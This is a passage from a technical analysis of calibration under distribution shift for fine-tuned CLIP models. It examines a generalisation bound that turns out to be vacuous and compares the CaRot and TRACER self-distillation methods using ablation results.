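The quantity $S$ depends on OOD images, so a developer without them can't compute it. Dong and Ma give a way to limit a related quantity using only ID data.

They study how a model can extrapolate to combinations of features that were absent from its training data. One of their examples is a model that predicts lightning storms from temperature and rainfall. On the west coast of the United States, the rainy season coincides with cold winter weather, but on the east coast it mostly doesn't. The two coasts have similar temperature ranges but different combinations of temperature and rainfall.

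An additive predictor can extrapolate to some new combinations of features. Suppose two features each take the value 0 or 1, and the training data give $f(0,0) = 0.1$, $f(1,0) = 0.4$ and $f(0,1) = 0.5$. Switching on the first feature adds 0.3 and switching on the second adds 0.4, so $f(1,1)$ must be 0.8 even if that combination never occurs in training. But if the training data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, they don't determine how much each feature contributes, so two additive predictors can agree on both combinations and still disagree on $(1,0)$.

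With continuous features, the risky case is one where two features almost always move together. Dong and Ma measure this risk with the ratio

$$\tau = \sup_{f, f'} \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f, f')}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f, f')},$$

the largest factor by which a disagreement between two predictors can grow from one domain to the other. For additive predictors, matching marginals and pairwise Gaussian features, they prove that

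$$\tau \le \frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the standardised covariance matrix. Covariance matrices are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so $\lambda_{\min}$ equals $\sigma_{\min}$.

The difference between two additive predictors is also additive, so it can be written as $u(x) = u_1(x_1) + \dots + u_d(x_d)$. We can assume each $u_i$ has mean zero, because a constant difference is the same size in both domains and can't make the ratio exceed the limit. Let $A$ be the sum of the average squares of the $u_i$. $A$ is the same in both domains because their marginals match.

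1. On OOD data, the pieces could all line up. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of $d$ numbers is at most $d$ times the sum of their squares, so the average of $u^2$ is at most $dA$.
2. On ID data, the pieces could partly cancel, which would hide the disagreement. If each piece is a multiple $a_i$ of its standardised feature, the average of $u^2$ is $a^\top \tilde{\Sigma} a$, where $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance matrix. This is at least $\lambda_{\min}$ times the sum of the $a_i^2$, or $\lambda_{\min} A$.
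3. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives $d / \lambda_{\min}$.

The Gaussian assumption extends step 2 to curved pieces. Each curved piece is a combination of particular polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated when their degrees differ, and if two features have correlation $\rho$, their polynomials of degree $n$ have correlation $\rho^n$. Dong and Ma prove that replacing every correlation with its $n$th power never lowers the smallest eigenvalue, so the linear pieces are the worst case.

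For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9 on ID data, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so the ratio can't exceed 2 / 0.1 = 20. If two predictors differ by $x_1 - x_2$, their average squared difference on ID data is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. If the correlation on OOD data is −1, the average is 4, which is 20 times as much. These predictors reach the limit because they differ along the direction in which the ID features vary least.

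In a simulation, Dong and Ma compared an additive model, made of two small neural networks that each received half of the features, with a single larger network that received all of them. The two had almost the same squared error on ID data (0.00100 and 0.00105). On OOD data, the additive model's error was 0.00118 and the single network's was 0.01235. The true function was additive, which favours the additive model, but the result shows how much restricting a model to additive functions can reduce OOD error when the true function is additive.

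The restriction is also necessary. Dong and Ma prove that if OOD data include inputs far from all the training inputs, a two-layer network can be zero on the training data and arbitrarily large elsewhere. Their guarantee can cover only an additive classifier on the features from CLIP's image encoder, not the whole encoder.

### From a ratio to an empty bound

The domain-adaptation argument needs a limit on $S$, which is a difference, but Dong and Ma's result limits a ratio. Oh and colleagues bridge the gap with the inequality

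$$\left|\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f,f') - \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f,f')\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f,f')}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f,f')} \le \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

The proof assumes that the OOD error is larger than the ID error. Neither error can exceed 1, so dividing the OOD error by the ID error cannot make it smaller. The difference between the errors is therefore at most their ratio, which gives the left-hand inequality. But this bound can be very loose. If the errors are 0.02 and 0.01, their difference is 0.01 and their ratio is 2, which is 200 times as large.

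The replacement makes the whole bound vacuous. Standardising the features puts a 1 in every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so here they add up to $d$ and average 1. The smallest can't exceed the average, which means that $\sigma_{\min} \le 1$ and

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} \ge d.$$

For CLIP ViT-B/16, the term that depends on $\sigma_{\min}$ is at least 512. The left side of the theorem is an average squared difference between two probabilities, so it is at most 1. Since no other term on the right is negative, the inequality holds for any images, labels and predictor. Better features don't make the bound informative, because raising $\sigma_{\min}$ from 0.01 to its maximum of 1 only lowers the term from 51,200 to 512, and neither value limits the OOD error.

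The term can be large even when there are few features. With two features, it is 20 when their correlation is 0.9 and still 2 when they are uncorrelated.

The faulty triangle inequality doesn't make the published theorem false, because the right side is at least 512, which is more than large enough to cover the missing factors. The proof also doesn't need to assume that OOD error exceeds ID error, because $S$ can't exceed 1 either way.

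Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound seems quite loose for models with many features, but they argue that their experiments support the method they built on it. They also list conditions under which they expect the inequality to approach equality, such as an unlimited number of training images. One condition requires the difference between the two errors to equal their ratio, which they rearrange as

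$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}^2}{\varepsilon_{\text{ID}} - 1}.$$

For any ID error between 0 and 1, the right side is negative. For example, an ID error of 0.5 would require an OOD error of −0.5. The OOD error is an average of squared differences, which can't be negative, so the condition can't hold and the bound can't become tight.

### Keeping the ratio as a multiplier

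A better use of Dong and Ma's result would leave the ratio as a ratio. In step 2 of the domain-adaptation argument, replace the addition of $S$ with multiplication by $\tau$, so that $\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f, f^*) \le \tau\, \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f, f^*)$. With the correct factors for squared distances, this gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f^*) + \frac{4d}{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f^*)\right).$$

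Dong and Ma prove a bound of this form for ordinary prediction error, with the factor of 2 for squared distances in the right places. If one $f_0$ in the class serves both domains, the inequality simplifies to

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}}\,\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}(f).$$

The product version isn't guaranteed to be true. It implies that a predictor with no ID error also has no OOD error, which the published theorem does not imply. It would also give different advice about training. Raising $\sigma_{\min}$ lowers the published sum by the same amount regardless of the ID error, but it lowers the product in proportion to the ID error. Training would therefore need to focus on the features that let an ID error grow.

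With 512 features, however, even this version is too weak to be useful. The multiplier is lowest, at 512, when the features are perfectly uncorrelated. Even then, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points in the OOD probabilities ($\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}} = 0.01$) would require an ID error below 0.00002, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.4 points.

Fine-tuned CLIP models are far from this. If an ImageNet ECE of 0.05 is carried over to the binary setting, $\varepsilon_{\text{ID}}$ is at least 0.0025. Multiplying by 512 gives 1.28, which again allows any OOD error. Lipsum-FT had the lowest ImageNet ECE of the five models compared earlier, at 0.0384. The limit on its OOD error would be about 0.75 at best, which corresponds to a typical error of 87 points.

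Dong and Ma also consider a stronger assumption that removes the factor $d$. They assume that the features form two groups and that each group has the same joint distribution in both domains. If all the features are jointly Gaussian and those within each group are uncorrelated and standardised, the multiplier is $2/\lambda_{\min}$. With a smallest eigenvalue of 0.1, the multiplier is 20, so an ID error of 0.0025 would limit the OOD error to 0.05, or a typical error of 22 points. This limit is meaningful, but it would require each group of perhaps 256 CLIP features to have the same joint distribution in photographs and in sketches, so only the relations between the two groups could change.

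### The inequality for classification error

The second inequality comes from splitting the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for sharpness. Oh and colleagues write the split as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f-c)^2\right] + 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[c^2\right].$$

Moving the 1 and the sharpness to the left leaves only the calibration part on the right. The proof then applies the bound on OOD calibration error to that part.

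The constant 1 is correct when the label is a vector with one entry per class, as in the Brier score for CLIP. For a single label of 0 or 1, the constant should be the share of positive labels. For example, if the label is a fair coin flip, a predictor that always returns 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, a calibration error of zero and a sharpness of 0.25. The formula gives a score of 0.75 with a constant of 1, and the correct 0.25 with a constant of 0.5, the share of positive labels. Using 1 weakens the inequality but doesn't make it false, because the share of positive labels is at most 1.

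The inequality adds no information about accuracy. Its left side is the calibration error in another form, so a model can have a low value there and still classify badly. The coin predictor is right only half of the time, yet its Brier score plus its sharpness, minus the correct constant, is zero. Even if a better bound forced the calibration part to zero, the Brier score could be as high as that of a model that always predicts the overall share of positive labels. To conclude that a model classifies well, one would also need to know that its sharpness is high on the shifted images, and the theorem gives no lower bound on sharpness.

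The theorem bounds the sum of classification error and sharpness. This is a much weaker result than the shared upper bound on OOD classification and calibration errors that Oh and colleagues describe.

### Do CLIP's features meet the assumptions?

Oh and colleagues discuss three of the assumptions. Because $x$ comes from the last layer of the image encoder, they assume that the distributions of the separate features overlap across the two domains. They don't measure this overlap, and the theorem requires the distributions to be identical, not just overlapping. They also note that how much the combinations of features change depends on the dataset: ImageNet-V2 probably shares most of its combinations with ImageNet, and ImageNet-Sketch shares far fewer.

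They also argue that a linear classifier on top of the encoder is naturally additive. This is true of its logits but not of the probabilities the theorem is about. Suppose each of two features adds 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The first feature raises the probability from 50% to 88% when the second is absent, but only from 88% to 98% when the second is present. An additive predictor would give the same increase in both cases. Using the linear score itself as the probability doesn't solve the problem, because Gaussian features are unbounded and the score would sometimes fall outside 0 to 1.

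Letting each $f_i$ take any shape causes a separate problem. The resulting class can fit any labels on images whose feature values all differ, so its pseudo-dimension is infinite, and so is the sampling term. The class has to be smaller for the sampling term to be informative. The limit on $\tau$ still holds for a smaller class, because it contains fewer pairs of predictors that could disagree.

Oh and colleagues concede that the features of neural networks don't generally satisfy the Gaussian assumption. They point to research showing that the outputs of infinitely wide networks are Gaussian processes, and suggest that the assumption becomes more realistic as models grow. But the standard results of this kind fix the images and describe how outputs vary across networks with random weights. The theorem needs the features of a single trained network to have a Gaussian distribution across images,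 and greater width doesn't guarantee that.

Finally, ImageNet has 1,000 classes, not two. One could match the usual meaning of calibration by letting $y$ record whether the top prediction is correct and letting $f$ be the model's confidence. But confidence is the largest of 1,000 softmax probabilities, which is even further from additive than the probability of a single class. Dong and Ma work with squared error for numerical predictions and leave classification as an open question.

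### How the singular value entered the theorem

The first version of the theorem had no singular value. In the manuscript that reviewers saw in early 2024, Oh and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ as an average absolute difference and proved that

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}}(f) \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{\text{ID}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\bar{\mathcal{H}}} + \Delta + \text{a sampling term}.$$

Here $d_{\bar{\mathcal{H}}}$ is a version of the H-divergence, a measure of how easily predictors from the class can distinguish two domains. For any two predictors and threshold $t$, each domain has some share of images on which the predictors differ by more than $t$. The divergence is twice the largest gap between the two domains' shares, over all pairs of predictors and all thresholds. The average absolute difference between two predictors on a domain equals the average of that domain's shares over all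 thresholds from 0 to 1, so it can't change between domains by more than half the divergence.

This version uses absolute differences, which obey the triangle inequality, so the steps that fail for squares are valid. It also doesn't require additive predictors or Gaussian features. Half the divergence is at most 1, so the bound can fall below 1 and be informative, though it may still be uninformative for flexible predictors. Dong and Ma observe that a closely related distance is large whenever the class contains a function that separates the two domains.

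The manuscript's second inequality left out the constant. For a perfectly calibrated model on two identical domains, the right side would shrink to zero as the sample grew, while the left side would stay at the share of positive labels. The final version removes this contradiction by subtracting 1.

*General Response* quotes other objections from the reviewers. One wrote that the theorem "appears commonplace in domain adaptation literature", with ID and OOD data merely replacing the usual source and target domains, and asked for a clearer link between the theorem and the training method. Another could see why the method would lower ID calibration error but found no explanation of why it would reduce the divergence.

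In reply, Oh and colleagues cited Dong and Ma for a connection between divergence and the smallest singular value. They also cited evidence that contrastive learning produces more diverse features than cross-entropy does. They speculated from these that contrastive fine-tuning keeps the small singular values relatively large and so reduces the divergence.

The final paper made this speculation part of the theorem. It replaced absolute differences with squared ones, matching the form of Dong and Ma's ratio, and replaced the divergence with $d/\sigma_{\min}$. Oh and colleagues justify the new term by pointing out that developers often have no OOD data from which to estimate a divergence. They also added a penalty to their training method, CaRot, to try to raise $\sigma_{\min}$.

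The change resolved the reviewer's question about the method, but it removed the part of the bound that compared the two domains. For a given model, $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is the same whether the shifted images are the near-copies in ImageNet-V2 or the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Only $\Delta$ can still differ between these datasets, and computing it requires labelled OOD images.

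## How does CaRot train for calibration, and which part does the work?

CaRot ("calibrated robust fine-tuning") is FLYP with two additions, one for each quantity in the theorem that a developer can influence using ImageNet alone. Oh and colleagues added an orthogonality constraint to raise the smallest singular value of the image features, and self-distillation to lower calibration error on ImageNet. In their experiments, self-distillation produces nearly all of the improvement in OOD calibration, while the constraint has almost no effect on it.

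### One training step

CaRot keeps two copies of CLIP, and both start with the zero-shot weights. Gradient descent trains the student, which becomes the final model. The teacher receives no gradients, and its weights are a slowly changing average of the student's. With a batch of $N = 512$ images, one step goes as follows:

1. Pair each image with a caption from a random template, as in FLYP, and encode the images and captions with the student.
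2. Compute FLYP's contrastive loss, divided by $2N$.
3. Compute a penalty on the last layer of the image encoder.
4. Encode the same images and captions with the teacher, and measure how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's.
5. Update both of the student's encoders to reduce the weighted sum of the three losses.
6. At every 500th step, move the teacher's weights towards the student's.

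The weighted sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MCL}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}} + 1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCL}}$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}}$ the orthogonality constraint and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}$ the self-distillation loss.

The constraint acts on the projection matrix $W_v$, which turns the vision transformer's 768 output numbers into CLIP's 512-dimensional image vector:

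$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OC}} = \lVert W_v^\top W_v - I \rVert_F^2.$$

The entries of $W_v^\top W_v$ are the inner products between the columns of $W_v$, and the penalty adds up their squared differences from the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns are perpendicular and have length one. Each column produces one coordinate of the image vector, so two nearly parallel columns would give nearly identical coordinates. Two unit columns with a cosine of 0.9 add 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 to the penalty. Perpendicular columns can still produce correlated coordinates, because the 768 numbers entering the projection are correlated with one another. The constraint therefore influences the smallest singular value only indirectly.

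For self-distillation, let $q_i^I$ be the student's probabilities for matching image $i$ to each of the $N$ captions in the batch, and $q_i^T$ its probabilities for matching caption $i$ to each image. A tilde marks the teacher's versions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{KL}(\tilde{q}_i^I \,\|\, q_i^I) + \text{KL}(\tilde{q}_i^T \,\|\, q_i^T)\right].$$

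The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It is large when the teacher gives an option substantial probability and the student gives it very little.

The teacher's weights $\psi$ are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights $\theta$, updated as $\psi \leftarrow \alpha\psi + (1-\alpha)\theta$. The momentum $\alpha$ rises to 0.9 over the first fifth of training and stays there. The teacher is updated about once every 500 steps, or about 50 times in a full run of about 25,000 steps. At a momentum of 0.9, the average age of the student weights in the teacher is about 4,500 steps, or nearly two epochs. The original zero-shot weights make up at most 35% of the teacher after two epochs, 7% halfway through training and 0.5% at the end.

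### What a soft target changes

Suppose a batch contains only four captions, and the image is a photograph of a lemon. The invented numbers below compare the student's current prediction with four possible training targets.

| Caption | Student | Hard label | Label smoothing | Teacher | CaRot's combined target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 97% | 100% | 92.5% | 80% | 85% |
| Orange | 2% | 0% | 2.5% | 15% | 11.3% |
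| Tennis ball | 0.7% | 0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Truck | 0.3% | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Training on the hard label raises the student's 97% confidence further. Label smoothing spreads 10% of the target evenly over the four captions, so the truck caption gets as much of it as the orange caption. The teacher gives more probability to captions for objects that resemble a lemon.

CaRot uses the hard label and the teacher together. For each matching direction, the contrastive loss has a weight of 0.5 and the distillation loss a weight of 1.5. The gradient of each loss with respect to the student's logits is the student's probabilities $q$ minus the target. If $y$ is the hard label and $\tilde{q}$ the teacher's prediction, the total is

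$$0.5(q - y) + 1.5(q - \tilde{q}) = 2\left(q - (0.25y + 0.75\tilde{q})\right).$$

The student therefore trains towards a target that is one-quarter hard label and three-quarters teacher. For the lemon, this target is 85%, so training lowers the student's confidence. For an unmistakable truck to which the teacher gave 99%, the target would be just over 99%. Label smoothing would set the target at 92.5% for both images, regardless of difficulty.

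In slides for a 2023 workshop, Oh and colleagues say they first tried label smoothing, then developed the teacher as a data-dependent version of it. They describe the teacher as a gradual blend of the pre-trained model, which is calibrated across many kinds of images, and the fine-tuned model, which is calibrated on ImageNet. The teacher's soft targets help only while it is less overconfident than the student.

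### Results on three backbones

| Backbone | Shift accuracy: zero-shot | FLYP | CaRot | Shift ECE: zero-shot | FLYP | CaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.39% | 59.40% | 62.55% | 0.0736 | 0.1836 | 0.0791 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.93% | 71.44% | 74.13% | 0.0711 | 0.1470 | 0.0737 |
| RN50 | 42.52% | 42.70% | 42.71% | 0.0955 | 0.2127 | 0.1714 |

Under distribution shift, CaRot has at most half of FLYP's calibration error on both vision transformers and is about three points more accurate. On ViT-B/16, it is also 1.5 points more accurate than Lipsum-FT under shift, and its ECE is 0.0123 lower, although Lipsum-FT is slightly more accurate and slightly better calibrated on ImageNet itself.

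Zero-shot CLIP still has the lowest average ECE under shift on all three backbones. The difference is small on the transformers, where CaRot's ECE is 7% higher on ViT-B/16 and 4% higher on ViT-L/14, while its ImageNet accuracy is more than 11 points higher. CaRot is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch with both transformers, but worse on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On ViT-B/16, for example, CaRot's ECE is 0.0699 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.0850 for zero-shot CLIP, and 0.1075 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.0780.

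CaRot works much less well on RN50, where it is no more accurate than FLYP under shift and its ECE is 1.8 times the zero-shot model's.

The exact RN50 figure is also uncertain. The detailed appendix table gives CaRot an average ECE of 0.1714 over the five shifts, but the five printed entries average 0.2109. The entries for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch are both 0.3435, and one of them is probably a copying error. If the printed average and the other four entries are right, the Sketch value should be 0.1459. The earlier version of CaRot in *General Response* averaged 0.1792 on RN50, which also makes 0.1714 more plausible than 0.2109.

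Oh and colleagues report that CaRot consistently outperforms the other fine-tuning methods on ImageNet-C, where they averaged the results for each of the 15 corruptions over five levels of severity. Its advantage is largest on corruptions that change the whole image, such as snow, fog, brightness and contrast, and smaller on fine-grained damage such as JPEG compression and elastic distortion. This agrees with the results on the natural datasets, since changes to a whole image are arguably closer to natural shifts. The paper shows the ImageNet-C results in bar charts without an overall average, so they are hard to compare numerically with the results on natural shifts.

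CaRot's losses also help modestly when most of CLIP's weights stay fixed. In *General Response*, adding them to the prompt-learning method MaPLe lowered its ECE on four shifts from 0.0972 to 0.0870, which is still well above the zero-shot model's ECE. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

### Which component matters

Oh and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with every combination of the constraint and self-distillation, using either cross-entropy or the contrastive loss as the main objective.

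| Main loss | Added terms | ImageNet ECE | Accuracy on shifts | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 0.0884 | 57.50% | 0.2186 |
| Cross-entropy | Constraint | 0.0874 | 59.10% | 0.2051 |
| Cross-entropy | Self-distillation | 0.0601 | 60.73% | 0.1698 |
| Cross-entropy | Both | 0.0634 | 60.11% | 0.1762 |
| Contrastive | None | 0.0635 | 59.40% | 0.1836 |
| Contrastive | Constraint | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
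| Contrastive | Self-distillation | 0.0523 | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| Contrastive | Both (CaRot) | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

With the contrastive loss, self-distillation alone cuts ECE under shift by 58%, from 0.1836 to 0.0772, while the constraint alone cuts it by 2%. Adding the constraint to self-distillation raises ECE slightly, to 0.0791, and the same happens with cross-entropy. The paper concludes that all three components improve OOD accuracy and calibration, but the constraint improves both only when self-distillation is absent.

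The constraint does have small benefits elsewhere. In the full method, it raises accuracy under shift by 0.27 points and lowers ImageNet ECE from 0.0523 to 0.0470. These differences come from single reported values, so chance could explain some of them.

Two variants also suggest that the orthogonality constraint is unimportant for OOD calibration. When Oh and colleagues replaced it with a direct penalty on the smallest singular value, ECE under shift was 0.0770, almost the same as with no constraint. They preferred the orthogonality constraint because it needs much less computation. When they also applied it to the text encoder's projection, ECE under shift got worse by 0.02.

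Other training choices matter more than the constraint. The early CaRot in *General Response* combined the contrastive loss with self-distillation, without the constraint, and its ECE under shift was 0.0917. The same combination scores 0.0772 in the final paper, a difference more than seven times the constraint's effect. On ViT-L/14, the early version scored 0.0686, better than both the final CaRot and the zero-shot model.

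Self-distillation raises accuracy and lowers confidence. Accuracy plus ECE gives a rough estimate of average confidence under shift. For FLYP on ViT-B/16, self-distillation lowers this estimate from 77.8% to 70.0% and raises accuracy by 2.9 points. By this estimate, lower confidence accounts for nearly three-quarters of the improvement in ECE.

The choice of main loss also makes a large difference. When the main loss is cross-entropy, self-distillation cuts ECE under shift by only 22%, to 0.1698, which is more than twice CaRot's. A difference in learning rate may be one cause. The cross-entropy baseline has the same scores as FT, which used a learning rate three times FLYP's. If the other cross-entropy runs also used the higher rate, their students and teachers would have moved away from the zero-shot weights faster. Part of the apparent benefit of combining the contrastive loss with self-distillation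 would then come from slower training.

An experiment with less data is consistent with this. Trained on only 116,000 images, the early version of CaRot in *General Response* had an ECE of 0.0877 under shift, 0.005 below FLYP's. On the full dataset, the difference was about 0.09. Ten epochs on the smaller dataset take fewer than 2,300 steps, so FLYP has much less time to become overconfident, and self-distillation has less overconfidence to prevent.

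### Self-distillation against label smoothing

Oh and colleagues compared label smoothing with a teacher, using the contrastive loss and the constraint in both cases. If softer targets were all that mattered, label smoothing should work as well as the teacher.

| Calibration method | ImageNet ECE | Accuracy on shifts | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| Label smoothing | 0.0475 | 59.60% | 0.1262 |
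| Self-distillation | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |

Self-distillation and label smoothing are almost equally well calibrated on ImageNet, but self-distillation has 37% lower calibration error (ECE) under shift. Its advantage therefore can't come from better ID calibration, which Oh and colleagues introduced it to improve. Higher accuracy is a better explanation. Under shift, self-distillation is 2.95 points more accurate and its ECE is 4.71 points lower, so accuracy could account for almost two-thirds of the difference in ECE.

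A teacher that starts as zero-shot CLIP shows the student how objects resemble one another, which uniform smoothing does not. It also keeps the student from moving away from the zero-shot weights as quickly. Either effect could preserve accuracy on renditions, where self-distillation gains the most over label smoothing (77.7% against 71.9%). The comparison includes only one label-smoothing result, so a different amount of smoothing might reduce the gap in ECE, but it is unlikely to recover the accuracy.

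The direction of the KL divergence may matter too. *General Response* compares CaRot with an earlier self-distillation method by Cheng and colleagues, designed for pre-training, which reverses the two distributions. That method had an ECE of 0.1558 under shift, against 0.0916 for CaRot. In the lemon example, where the teacher gives the orange 15% and the student gives it 2%, CaRot's divergence is 0.23 and the reversed one is 0.13. CaRot penalises the student's low probability for the orange more heavily because it weights each option by the teacher's probability, while the reversed version weights it by the student's.

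### TRACER's teacher

A weakness of an EMA teacher is that it catches up with its student. If the student's weights stop changing, each update multiplies the gap between the two models' weights by the momentum. With a momentum of 0.9, the gap falls to 35% of its original size after ten updates and below 10% after 22. Once the two models make the same predictions, the distillation gradient is zero, leaving only the hard labels as targets. Learning rates usually shrink towards the end of training, so the student's weights change more slowly and the teacher's influence fades just as the student fits its training images most closely.

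TRACER, which Asadollahzadeh and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces the EMA with a weighted moving average (WMA) over the whole training path. If $\theta_k$ are the student's weights after step $k$, the teacher after step $t$ is

$$\psi_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{t} \kappa(\tau_k)\,\theta_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{t} \kappa(\tau_k)}, \qquad \kappa(\tau) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}},$$

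where $\tau_k$ is the fraction of the planned training run completed at step $k$. The function $\kappa$ is U-shaped, so the beginning and end of training count most. In the final teacher, the first tenth of training has about 20% of the weight, as does the last tenth. The teacher doesn't need to store old copies of the student, because each update can mix the current student into the existing average in the right proportion.

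TRACER's teacher can end training closer to the zero-shot weights than CaRot's. Suppose the student moves away from the zero-shot weights in a straight line and slows down with a cosine learning-rate schedule, as in TRACER. At the end of training, TRACER's teacher is about 35% of the way back from the student to the zero-shot weights, which makes it a WiSE-FT average with an $\alpha$ of about 0.65. A CaRot teacher with a momentum of 0.9 and an update every 500 steps is only about 5% of the way back.

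Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also compare TRACER with a teacher fixed at the zero-shot weights. In their linear model, a fixed teacher leaves the student permanently between the zero-shot weights and the best weights for the new task. With a distillation strength of 1, the student stops exactly halfway between them in the directions covered by the fine-tuning images. They prove that a student with a WMA teacher eventually reaches the best weights for the new task. But their proof covers any moving average whose update weights add up to infinity, which includes an ordinary EMA.

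Their other theorem gives a minimum for the gap that remains when training stops. If the student moves steadily in one direction, the gap is at least the distance it has moved times the zero-shot weights' share of the teacher. For a run of 25,000 steps, that share is about 0.3% for TRACER, slightly less than the 0.5% for an EMA with a constant momentum of 0.9 on CaRot's schedule, so the guaranteed gap is tiny for both. TRACER's much larger gap in the straight-line example comes from the weight it gives to early training as a whole, not just the starting point. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited training, the gap can vanish for a WMA teacher too.

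During ImageNet training, the KL divergence between teacher and student fell steadily with an EMA teacher but stayed higher and more stable with the WMA teacher, which was also less confident. With both teachers updated at every step, the divergence dropped to almost zero very quickly for the EMA teacher but not for the WMA teacher.

Updating the teacher at every step puts CaRot at a disadvantage in this comparison, because CaRot normally updates its teacher every 500 steps. If the momentum stayed at 0.9, the average age of the weights in the EMA teacher would have fallen from about 4,500 steps to nine. Raising the momentum to about 0.9998 would have kept the average age roughly the same. The result shows that an EMA's momentum has to suit its update interval. The WMA largely avoids this problem by spreading its averaging weights over the planned length of training.

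TRACER also changes the distillation loss. It drops CaRot's orthogonality constraint and adds four distillation terms to the contrastive loss, with a total strength of 0.9:

- Feature distillation penalises the squared distance between the student's and teacher's vectors.
- Contrastive relational distillation compares their matching probabilities within the batch, exactly as CaRot does.
- Interactive contrastive learning matches the student's images to the teacher's captions, and the teacher's images to the student's captions.
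- Cross knowledge distillation compares the probabilities from these mixed pairs with the teacher's own.

### TRACER against CaRot

| Backbone | Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Accuracy on shifts | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CaRot | 83.13% | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |
| ViT-B/16 | TRACER | 82.76% | 0.0446 | 64.07% | 0.0732 |
| ViT-L/14 | CaRot | 86.95% | 0.0349 | 74.13% | 0.0737 |
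| ViT-L/14 | TRACER | 86.27% | 0.0507 | 75.32% | 0.0732 |
| RN50 | CaRot | 76.12% | 0.0471 | 42.71% | 0.1714 or 0.2109 |
| RN50 | TRACER | 76.48% | 0.0470 | 42.73% | 0.1807 |

TRACER's clearest gain is in accuracy under shift, which rises by 1.5 points on ViT-B/16 and 1.2 on ViT-L/14, though TRACER loses some ImageNet accuracy. Its calibration gains are smaller. On ViT-B/16, its ECE under shift is 0.006 lower than CaRot's and practically equal to the zero-shot model's 0.0736. In the appendix, TRACER is better calibrated than CaRot on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but slightly worse calibrated on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

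On ViT-L/14, the two methods are tied under shift, and TRACER's ECE on ImageNet is 45% higher than CaRot's. Zero-shot CLIP is slightly better calibrated under shift than either, with an ECE of 0.0711. On both transformers, TRACER's accuracy gain over CaRot is larger than its reduction in ECE, so there is no sign that its predictions are less confident on average. Its better calibration probably comes from its higher accuracy.

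TRACER's apparent calibration gain on RN50 depends on the probable copying error in CaRot's table. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues reproduce the row with the repeated 0.3435 and give its average as 0.2109, which makes TRACER's 0.1807 look like an improvement. If the original average of 0.1714 is correct, TRACER is worse on RN50, and their claim of consistent calibration gains on all three backbones does not hold.

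TRACER trains faster than CaRot. On an NVIDIA H100 GPU, an epoch with ViT-B/16 takes about 16 minutes for standard fine-tuning, 22 for TRACER and 29 for CaRot. The seven-minute difference probably comes from something other than CaRot's orthogonality penalty, such as the implementation. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute CaRot's extra time to the penalty, whose computation grows with the cube of the feature dimension. But the penalty needs only about 0.2 billion multiplications per step on ViT-B/16, while the image encoder needs billions for every image in the batch.

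It is also unclear how much of TRACER's accuracy comes from the new teacher, because none of the ablations keeps the four-part loss and swaps only the WMA for a well-tuned EMA. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues say that comparing TRACER with a fixed teacher isolates the WMA's contribution. Averaged over four shifts, the fixed teacher reaches 59.55% and TRACER 65.46%. But the fixed-teacher average matches, to one decimal place, the knowledge-distillation result that Nam and colleagues published, so it probably comes from their cross-entropy training. If so, the comparison would change the loss as well as the teacher.

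In a small but cleaner comparison, the researchers trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on coloured digits, where colour was an easy shortcut. Direct fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the original digits from 96.8% to 59.0%. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points with a fixed teacher and 0.1 with a moving one. In this test, having a teacher mattered far more than whether the teacher moved.

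### What TRACER's ablations add

Distillation strength greatly affects calibration, even with the WMA teacher. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues tried 14 values on ViT-B/16, and five of them show the trend.

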